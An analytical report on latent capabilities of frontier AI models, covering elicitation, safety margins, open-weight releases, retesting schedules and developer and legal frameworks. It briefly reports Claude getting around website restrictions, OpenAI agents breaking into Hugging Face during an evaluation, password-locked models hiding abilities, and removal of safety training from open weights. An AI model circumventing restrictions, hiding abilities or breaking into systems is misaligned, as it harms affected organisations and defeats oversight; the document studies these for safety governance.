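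Several other checks guard against mistakes and manipulation. A score that drops after the tester has excluded or repeated some runs is evidence of gaming, since those corrections should only raise it. A model that does much better on the practice tasks than on the test tasks may have a scaffold that fits only the practice tasks. If six attempts at one task earn 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 points out of ten, the task may be ambiguous or the software unreliable. METR also recommends trying the procedure on a model with known abilities, or on a "password-locked" model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should bring out the hidden ability. Conversely, a model that has seen the solutions in training may look dangerous when it is only reciting them, so testers should look for signs such as long passages copied from an existing solution.

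At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they consider any safety margin they used to be sufficient. METR would like both declarations checked afterwards, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what the model later does. Lehmann and colleagues would have refuted the first declaration within weeks if anyone had signed it for Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard scaffold.

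METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as it expected. Developers have since found ways to reduce some failures of the second type, which the guidelines call "real". One of METR's examples was an agent that could not fit everything it had learned during a long task into the text it could read at once. Developers now train models to summarise their own notes to deal with this. Another example was weak reasoning about hard technical concepts, which reasoning training has since improved. A "real" failure in these guidelines is one that nobody knew how to fix at the time, so the category can contain a good deal of latent capability. The score leaves that capability out, so the safety margin has to cover it.

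### Acting below the dangerous level

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers take protective measures, such as restricting a release, before a model reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous. Later enhancements could then improve the model without making it dangerous. Developers can build in this margin by lowering the success rate needed to pass a task or the number of tasks a model must pass. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, and met an evaluation threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

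Requiring only a low pass rate makes sense because research shows that reinforcement learning can often turn an occasional success into a reliable one. But this standard works only if testers give the model enough attempts. If a model's true success rate on a task is 10 percent, ten attempts will all fail 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), and the tester will record a failure. With thirty attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 4 percent.

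Other margins are measured in compute. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer between its tests and the threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, called for tests that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" before a model reached a critical level. Both companies were thinking largely of how much models would grow between rounds of tests, but compute can also measure enhancements to a single model.

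The formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how long a sixfold margin would last. With a total headroom of 32-fold, and half of the remainder found every nine months, outsiders would use up the margin about nine and a half months after release. If they found half every three months, it would last just over three months, and if they needed 24 months, it would last more than two years. With a total headroom of only threefold, the margin would never run out. These inputs are illustrations rather than measurements, and their spread reflects how little anyone knows about the right size for a margin. The calculation also assumes that testers got everything out of the model that people already knew how to get, which is often untrue.

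### Anthropic's test and the techniques it left out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) replaced a fixed margin with a judgment. Before releasing a notably more capable model under its existing safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those that a group with moderate resources could use without large custom infrastructure or confidential information.

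To make this case, Anthropic's researchers had to identify the most likely ways someone could cause harm with the model and design tests for the skills involved. They had to try to elicit those skills with the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker might use, on versions of the model without the safety training that could hide an ability. They then informally forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. Anthropic left a margin for customers who might fine-tune the model through its products and for thieves who might steal the weights in the following months. It admitted that "estimating these future effects is very difficult given the state of research today".

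If the researchers could not make the case that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. Uncertainty alone could therefore lead to stricter safeguards.

The rule made an exception for "surprising" gains, which may include the largest ones. A company should be able to foresee a better version of an existing scaffold, but could hardly foresee a new kind of training such as reasoning training. However, a margin wide enough to cover every surprise would rule out nearly every release. The rule also ignored groups with confidential data or unusual resources, although Anthropic dealt with some of the most capable attackers in separate thresholds.

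Such a judgment depends on the quality of the tests behind it. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which a model writes several answers and the best one counts. It believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described the problem more mildly, saying the company might have got "slightly better" performance with these techniques.

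An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy wrote more bluntly in an online discussion that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk of crossing them to remain low even with better elicitation. That is easier to believe than the claim that little was missing. Davidson and colleagues had found that such techniques could help considerably, and both techniques had been public for years by then, so these were gaps in the testing rather than future discoveries.

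The mistake was harmless this time because the model was far from the thresholds. But if the margin also has to cover testers' omissions, less of it is left for later enhancements, and the same omission would be much more serious in a model close to a threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on rough predictions and observations. It considered the risk small as long as abilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, and said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

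### How developers allow for later gains in 2026

Anthropic kept the "surprising advances" test in the next version of its policy, from May 2025, and dropped it in the February 2026 rewrite. By then the test had become hard to apply. That month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

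Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company publishes regular Risk Reports, which must cover what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. For chemical and biological weapons of known types, Anthropic has promised to keep filters on the model's inputs and outputs, rewards for people who find ways around them, and exemptions for trusted users. Once a company treats its models as past a threshold, it needs to know whether the safeguards will still hold when somebody finds a better way to use the model, and how far off the next threshold is. How far below the first threshold the models started no longer matters. Anthropic's next threshold concerns novel weapons.

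Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps an explicit margin by setting a lower "alert threshold" for each critical capability level. This threshold should warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company's testers try to use suitable scaffolds and amounts of inference compute, so that they assess both the model and the systems people are likely to build with it. In April 2026 the company also added "tracked" levels, which cover significant risks at lower levels of capability and call for proportionate safeguards.

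Google DeepMind cautions, with good reason, that others may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to put in much more effort than it does, so it can also judge a model by how much the model speeds up the company's own research. This reasoning fits the evidence on coding agents, where outsiders have struggled to beat the developers. It would not apply to biology or cyberattacks, where a government may have expertise and data that no AI company has.

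When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind investigates and draws up a response. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may raise the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first threshold was a poor guess, as many must be. But a company under commercial pressure can also decide that its margin is larger than it first estimated, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two cases apart unless the company publishes its reasons.

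The other common approach is to describe test results as a lower bound, as OpenAI does in the safety document for GPT-6 Astra. This is honest, but a lower bound alone doesn't show how far the model's capabilities might exceed it.

### Asking what a particular attacker could do

Goemans and colleagues prefer to ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, so testers must specify an attacker. A lone fraudster with $5,000 and three months can try published scaffolds and a cheap fine-tune, while a government with $10 million and two years can do much more. The testers can then spend a similar sum, or spend less and extrapolate.

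This is easier to apply than a rule about surprising advances, because people can check whether a budget was realistic. But the answer goes out of date, since the fraudster's $5,000 buys more computing and better agents every year. A developer that wants the answer to hold for two years has to estimate what the same money will buy by then, which brings back the forecasting problem. Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate everything outsiders might elicit, even with a standard that changes over time.

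They therefore want developers to watch what happens after release. Developers could exchange information about attackers with other organisations and follow agent leaderboards and sites such as GitHub and Reddit, where people post new methods. When a new technique appears, they could assess their released models again. Developers watching these public channels would have learned of nearly every discovery in the previous section's table within days, but they would not learn of a method that a criminal group keeps to itself. For secret data and other restricted assets, Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national security authorities, although they warn that results from one such partnership may not apply to another.

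Goemans and colleagues expect some kinds of gain to be easier to forecast than others. The gains from extra inference compute look the most predictable, since performance tends to rise with compute along fairly regular curves. The gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and for restricted assets even the current gains are difficult to measure. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers cannot yet base safety decisions on such forecasts, and the evidence on discovery lags supports them. In mid-2024, a forecaster could have drawn a reasonable curve for GPT-4o's performance with more tokens, but would have had no curve from which to predict the gains from reasoning training.

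They also propose rules for others besides the model's developer. A company whose scaffold makes a model much more capable could test the result and take some responsibility for it. Developers could review a model again before letting customers use it with much longer reasoning. Cloud companies could look for suspicious content or unusual bursts of inference. Societies could prepare for failures, for example by having firms that make DNA to order screen their customers' purchases.

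Critics who think that the base model sets the limit on capabilities would keep the rules focused on the few companies that train the best models. Goemans and colleagues want to add to those rules rather than replace them, which removes most of the conflict. The practical objections are harder to answer. Thousands of companies build products on these models, and regulators would have to find the few that matter. Rules for organisations can become a paperwork exercise or favour large incumbents. Monitoring by cloud companies raises problems under privacy law, and it is unclear whether misuse uses enough computing to be noticed. Fine-tuning often would not, since a useful training run can take only a few chip-hours, but an attack that needs billions of tokens would be easier to detect. Goemans and colleagues concede most of these difficulties, but reply that it would be worse to start preparing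 only after the present rules have failed. Their reply is a good argument for research and trials, but a weaker one for imposing all of the rules now.

### What a large margin costs

A developer that leaves a margin treats models as dangerous before they are. If effective compute at the frontier grows sixfold a year, a sixfold margin brings restrictions forward by a year, and a hundredfold margin by about two and a half years. If it grows thirtyfold a year, the same margins bring them forward by about six months and 16 months. During that time, doctors, programmers and security researchers may have to do without a model that would have helped them, or use one that refuses some of their legitimate questions.

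The burden of leaving a margin also falls on the most careful companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if one company stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, but a wide margin at one company does little to reduce the risk from a rival's equally capable model. That is a reason to set margins through common rules.

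A developer can reduce the burden of keeping a margin by controlling access to its model. Davidson and colleagues expected developers to need a smaller margin if they monitored how people used a model and cut off risky enhancements, for instance by disabling a feature or limiting the number of requests. A company could also release a model to a small group first. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could block some of a model's responses, switch users to a weaker model for certain subjects or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

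The margin can be much smaller if the company can still intervene, because it then has to cover only the time the company takes to notice a problem and act. In the earlier illustrative case of a 32-fold headroom and a nine-month halving time, if the company needs three months to discover a dangerous enhancement and restrict the model, outsiders can gain at most a factor of about two before it does. A twofold margin would be enough, as long as the company keeps its assessment up to date. If nobody can recall the model, as with open weights, the margin would have to cover the full factor of 32.

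That comparison makes monitoring look somewhat better than it is. Discoveries come in jumps, and a single tenfold gain would exceed a twofold margin on the day someone found it. An attacker may also split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests, or need only one success before the company reacts. Monitoring also works only when the model runs on the company's own computers. If somebody steals the weights, the small margin is the only protection left, so a company that relies on monitoring to release models earlier also has to protect the weights better.

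## Models whose weights anyone can download

When someone finds a dangerous new use for a hosted model, the company that runs it can change its filters, close accounts or take the model offline. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these options on the day of release. It therefore has to judge the model by everything people may later get it to do, including with methods that nobody has invented yet.

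### What publication makes permanent

Weights are files that people can copy without limit. The developer can delete its own copy, but other copies keep working on computers it does not control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes the risk of misuse of such a model with dangerous capabilities as "persistent and irreversible".

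Anyone with the files can also train the model further, whereas customers of a hosted model can use only the fine-tuning the company sells. The same access lets people undo the model's safety training. AISI notes that this is often easy, and that monitoring, filters and bans work only while somebody controls access to the model.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it after they download it. A company that hosts a model can notice a customer with unusual results and look into how they got them, but an open-weight developer learns of a new enhancement only if the person who found it tells others. The developer's estimate of the model's abilities can therefore go out of date without its knowledge.

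Running a model is harder than downloading it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Most people would have to rent the hardware or pay a hosting company, which could watch for misuse. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip catch up with the best models within a year.

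### Retired models and stolen ones

Companies eventually retire the models they host. OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, about three and a half years after it began selling access to them. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after release. Anthropic retired Claude 2.1 that same month, at 20 months old.

When a company retires a model that it only hosted, the public can no longer search for ways to enhance it. Chen and colleagues' agents improved Gemma-2-2B two years after its release. If Google had only hosted that model and had retired it as quickly as Anthropic retired Claude 2.1, nobody outside the company could have run the experiment. In the illustrative case of a 32-fold headroom and a nine-month halving time, a model withdrawn after five months would still have about a tenfold gain left to find.

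An open-weight model has no retirement date. AISI counts this among the benefits of openness, because users get a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. People can also go back to an old model whenever a new method appears.

Stolen weights are much like published ones, because the thief can fine-tune the model, remove its safety training and run it unobserved for as long as they like. Fewer people will experiment with a stolen model than with a public one, which should slow the discovery of new capabilities. But a group able to rob an AI company probably has money and skill, will keep its findings secret, and may hold a better model than any public one. Retiring a model doesn't remove the danger of theft if the company keeps a copy of the weights.

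### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. The refusal rate is a poor measure of what someone could do with the model after removing the refusals. In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI tried to estimate what a capable attacker could get the larger one to do.

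OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level on OpenAI's scale in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model at the High level in biology gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

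In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and kept the resulting versions private. They left out the third danger on OpenAI's list, AI that improves itself, because the model was far from the High level in that area.

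The comparison models were o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Fine-tuning helped in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing, but did little in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions remained below o3 overall, though in biology they matched or slightly outperformed the other open-weight models. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company released it.

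The study is a serious attempt to measure latent capability before an irreversible decision. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match at the time. It was also judging its own product, but anyone can download gpt-oss and try to beat the result.

### What such a study cannot cover

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple, and they thought more elaborate scaffolds or further pre-training might have achieved more.

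OpenAI attributed the small gain in cybersecurity to the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on a promising approach, which caused most of the failures. The model had already had a lot of training as an agent, so OpenAI was not surprised that more training in security changed little. But later scaffolds and training methods have often improved these habits, so a weakness that OpenAI could not fix in the summer of 2025 may be easy to fix in 2027.

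The result also applies only to attackers in 2025. Attackers will still have the weights in 2030, and they will be able to fine-tune the model on reasoning from newer models.

The comparison with o3 leaves some doubt about how far a model is from OpenAI's High threshold. A few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A model that scores below o3 is below High by OpenAI's reckoning, but nobody outside the company can tell from this how much enhancement it would need to reach High.

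Further training may increase other dangerous capabilities more readily than the two in the study. AISI reports that small open models trained specifically to persuade people can rival much larger ones, and that this training increased persuasiveness more than making models larger did. An evaluator who looked only at a small model's size and general ability would miss how persuasive it could become.

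### How far open-weight models trail

The best hosted models are still ahead of the best open-weight ones, and several groups have estimated the gap. Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day between January and late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better than it. A stricter version requires the open-weight model to have the higher score.

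CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects. AISI tested it and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, only in computer security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) give later estimates. Raschka counted how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that hosted models had already achieved.

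| Source | Date | Open-weight models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best available since January | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in security | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, in security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
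| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind depend heavily on the tests. DeepSeek's own published results implied that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. AISI put it five months behind on short security tasks, and CAISI eight months behind overall. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. *How far behind are open models* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

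Epoch AI says the true lag may also be longer because the leading companies do not always release their best models. Low-effort testing, however, makes the lag look longer than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not look for scaffolds or settings that suited them. CAISI used a basic scaffold and a budget of about a million tokens for its security and main programming tests, well below the budgets at which recent models stop improving.

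On this evidence, four to eight months is a reasonable range for the lag in 2026, and longer lags within that range are more likely for difficult, unfamiliar work. The lag in security seems to have shortened since 2025, when AISI measured 6 to 10 months, but Barry's later figure is not evidence that it is still shrinking.

### How enhancements shorten the wait

All of these estimates compare models roughly as they were at release. They show when a new open-weight model reached an older standard, but someone may reach that standard sooner by improving an open-weight model that is already available.

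Suppose a hosted model first shows some ability in January. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by six months, defenders expect an open-weight model with the same ability in July. In March a developer releases an open-weight model that performs like the hosted models of the previous September, four months behind the January model. In May somebody finds an enhancement that improves the March model as much as four months of progress would. The ability is now openly available two months earlier than defenders expected, although no new model has come out since March.

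An enhancement of that size would not be unusual. Four months of progress is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.8 if effective compute at the frontier grows sixfold a year, or by 3.1 if it grows thirtyfold. Many techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues produced larger gains than that on the tests where they worked well.

Cheap inference also helps. For one of AISI's simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could make about 70 attempts with the open-weight model. If each attempt independently had a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 76 percent. More attempts will not help if the model never gets past a certain step. Wallace and colleagues also point out that many failed attempts may expose an attacker on a live system.

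UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Further training can often make an occasional success reliable, so Kimi K3 may be closer to the leaders than the averages suggest. The simulated network had no active defenders, however, and a real one would be harder to attack.

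Hosted models can usually benefit from the same enhancements. Newer models have also gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so a method that improves an open-weight model may improve the best hosted models even more. The lag between the two groups can then stay the same or grow while both become more dangerous. Someone worried about a particular ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network, needs to know when any open-weight model will have it, rather than how far that model is behind the leaders.

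Goemans and colleagues argue that restrictions on the leading models depend largely on those models staying ahead. If extra inference lets an open-weight model do the same job, an attacker doesn't need to trick a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards.

### Does the lag give defenders time?

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only hosted models have a dangerous ability, their developers can restrict it, and security teams can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in security ability AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have given defenders until some time between August and November. However, AISI cautions that past lags do not show whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

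*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) argues more generally that as training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a model of a given ability, but the companies that spend the most can also build better ones. Those companies tend to reach dangerous abilities first and can use their lead for defence, for instance by offering software that detects attacks by weaker models. They can also run many more copies of their models than an attacker can.

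Pilz and colleagues write about the falling cost of training new models, but much of their argument also applies to enhancements. If a new scaffold improves everyone's models, a defender with a better model and more computing power should stay ahead. They warn that this lead will not be enough where attack is easier than defence. For example, even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

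Defenders also have to act quickly enough. A defence protects people only after thousands of organisations have installed it, and a hospital that takes two years to introduce new software will gain little from a seven-month head start.

Attackers can learn where a weakness was from the fix that repairs it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. In such cases, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, however far open-weight models trail in general.

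Another weakness of the argument is that defenders get a warning only if a hosted model shows the ability first. Step-by-step prompting improved a whole generation of large models at about the same time. If someone discovers a similar method for a dangerous task, and it works on both the best hosted models and the open-weight models already in circulation, defenders will not have months to prepare. The discovery might even come from work on an open-weight model, because outsiders can experiment with it more freely.

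The lag is therefore most useful for abilities that hosted models have already shown with ordinary methods, and it gives very little assurance about abilities that nobody has shown yet. Even for abilities already shown, defenders would be wise to plan for the short end of the range, since later enhancements can only make them arrive sooner.

### What outside researchers and defenders gain

Much of what researchers know about latent capability comes from open-weight models. Muennighoff and colleagues needed the weights to find out how much training on 1,000 examples could improve a model. Yue and colleagues needed base models to test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, and developers of hosted models rarely offer their base models to the public. These results also help people judge hosted models, because developers train them with similar methods.

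Independent researchers can look for flaws in the same way. The developer of a hosted model can limit what outsiders test, and can change the model before anyone repeats an experiment. Published weights stay the same, so others can check a result years later. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights.

Open-weight models also let defenders work on their own computers without sending confidential data to another company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a security evaluation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic in the same article considers this overstated, because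 criminals can change their tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The incident shows that defenders sometimes use open-weight models against real break-ins, but one case cannot settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

### Comparing a release with what is already available

Supporters of open release argue that a new model should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do. In their view, if an attacker can download an equally capable model from another developer, keeping the new one private protects nobody and deprives others of its benefits. OpenAI relied partly on this argument to justify releasing gpt-oss, after finding that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of its biology tests.

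Hosted models belong in the comparison too, because people can sometimes get around their safeguards. For their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone who got around the safeguards might obtain.

This is a fair way to assess one release, but it can miss the total increase over a series of them. If every new open-weight model is 5 percent more capable than the best one before it, each release makes little difference, but after ten the best model is 63 percent more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

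A comparison at release also misses capabilities that nobody has elicited yet. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models in the same way, so those models could probably do more than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss probably added less risk than it seemed to. But a new model may respond better to later enhancements than older ones do. In that case, the risk it adds will grow after release, when the developer can no longer act on it. A fairer comparison would put the same effort into eliciting every model's capabilities and measure how fast each one improves.

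A developer can learn more about a model by hosting it for a while before publishing the weights. Outsiders would have time to try new prompts and scaffolds, and the developer could still decide not to publish. Hosting would not reveal every capability, since hosted access rarely allows unrestricted fine-tuning. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, eleven days later. The British and American institutes published their preliminary results on 23 July. Of the nine dated discoveries behind the estimate of latent capability, only Imbue's scaffold for Gemini 3.1 Pro certainly appeared within eleven days of the model's release. Six months of hosting would have been long enough for at least six of the nine to appear.

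## When to test a released model again

A test result gets less reliable as people find better ways to use the model, but few rules require anyone to test the model again. Anthropic made the most detailed attempt to set an interval between tests. Its policy first required new tests every three months, later every six months, and now requires regular reports on risk.

### From three months to six

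Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The three-month rule directly addressed latent capability because it applied even if the company trained nothing new.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that the extra days had improved the elicitation. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic gives the broader reason that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is a fair argument, since a hurried test that leaves out basic techniques may be worth less than a careful one three months later.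 But the longer interval also gave outsiders twice as long to unlock capabilities that the last test had missed.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would routinely make a preliminary check of new models and, where needed, existing ones. A full assessment followed if automated tests showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. The six-month rule used calendar time because Anthropic could not measure how much the methods had added. Anthropic aimed to finish full testing within about a month, so a result could be seven months old before a new one replaced it.

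A critic in an online discussion objected that the word "routinely" set no date, and would have preferred a promise of a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee answered that the rule already meant this. Another participant pointed out that the new rule seemed to set when testing must start, while the old rule had set when it must end. Setting a start date makes sense when nobody knows how long thorough testing will take, but it leaves no deadline for new results. The critic thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but would not be once models came close to a threshold and progress sped up.

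Another weakness of the rule was that it compared each model with the last fully assessed one, so a company that fully tested a new model every few months might never retest its older ones. Often this would do no harm, because if the newest model stays below a threshold with the best current techniques, its weaker predecessors almost certainly do too. But once the newest model is above the threshold, its result doesn't show whether its predecessors are too, and they may still be running with lighter safeguards.

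### Regular reports in place of regular tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced Risk Reports. Under the wording now in force, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each report covers every model the public can use. For each model, Anthropic must give evaluation results and any other evidence it considered, although it may group similar models. The policy doesn't explicitly require new tests of old models, so Anthropic can rely on earlier results if it thinks they still hold.

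Older models can therefore get little space in risk reports. In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the section on misaligned models runs to more than sixty pages, but only about one page covers models other than the two main ones. That is reasonable for misalignment, where the most capable models are the main worry, but it would be harder to defend for weapons, since an attacker can use whichever model has the weakest protection.

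Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks. A new scaffold that greatly improves a two-year-old model fits neither case, so its analysis would wait for the next report. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. A discovery made the day after one report's cut-off date might therefore not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months.

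Anthropic can publish sooner. Its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), is part of an effort to issue separate reports on its models' behavior more often. It describes, among other things, cases in which Claude got around restrictions on websites. The same format would suit a newly discovered ability.

Competition was Anthropic's main public reason for the February rewrite of its policy, but an employee who led the rewrite gave another in a personal post. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, and he had felt enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. Such pressure would be a particular problem for retesting, because a company that has already cleared a model gains nothing commercially by testing it again and may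 lose a product. A company can more easily be candid in a report that only has to describe the risk, but a bad result then obliges it to do less.

The critics focus on who judges the evidence. GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

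Outside review partly addresses this complaint. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More frequent testing might not have settled the disagreement about the threshold, which was partly about how to interpret the evidence. The review also appeared almost four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

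### What other companies and the law require

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version sets no interval. It applies to new models that advance the frontier, and to released models when OpenAI changes the conditions of use so much that its earlier findings no longer apply, for example by publishing the weights. OpenAI also commits to tracking new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed, which leaves the timing to the company.

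In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its 2025 framework, it mentioned only regular evaluation. Its current alert thresholds are meant to leave enough margin to last until the next assessment, so they work only if someone has a realistic idea of when that will be.

The closest thing to a legal duty to retest is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Goemans and colleagues cite its requirement to monitor models after release as a sign that rules are starting to cover models after launch. A signatory must update its risk assessment when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include new tools, more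 inference compute, serious incidents and developments that undermine the earlier tests. For its most capable models, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. How much this exception matters depends on what "capabilities" means. If outsiders publish a scaffold that doubles what a model can do, the company could argue that nothing has changed because the weights are the same. The rule about undermined tests should still apply, but only if the company accepts that the scaffold undermines the tests.

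American state laws focus on developers' procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also publish an assessment when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but a scaffold built by an outsider is not a modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor may well ask how old a company's test results are, but auditing a developer does not mean testing each of its models again.

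| Rule | New tests of an unchanged released model | Regular schedule | Events that require action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Yes, where needed | Full assessment after six months of new methods | Fourfold effective compute |
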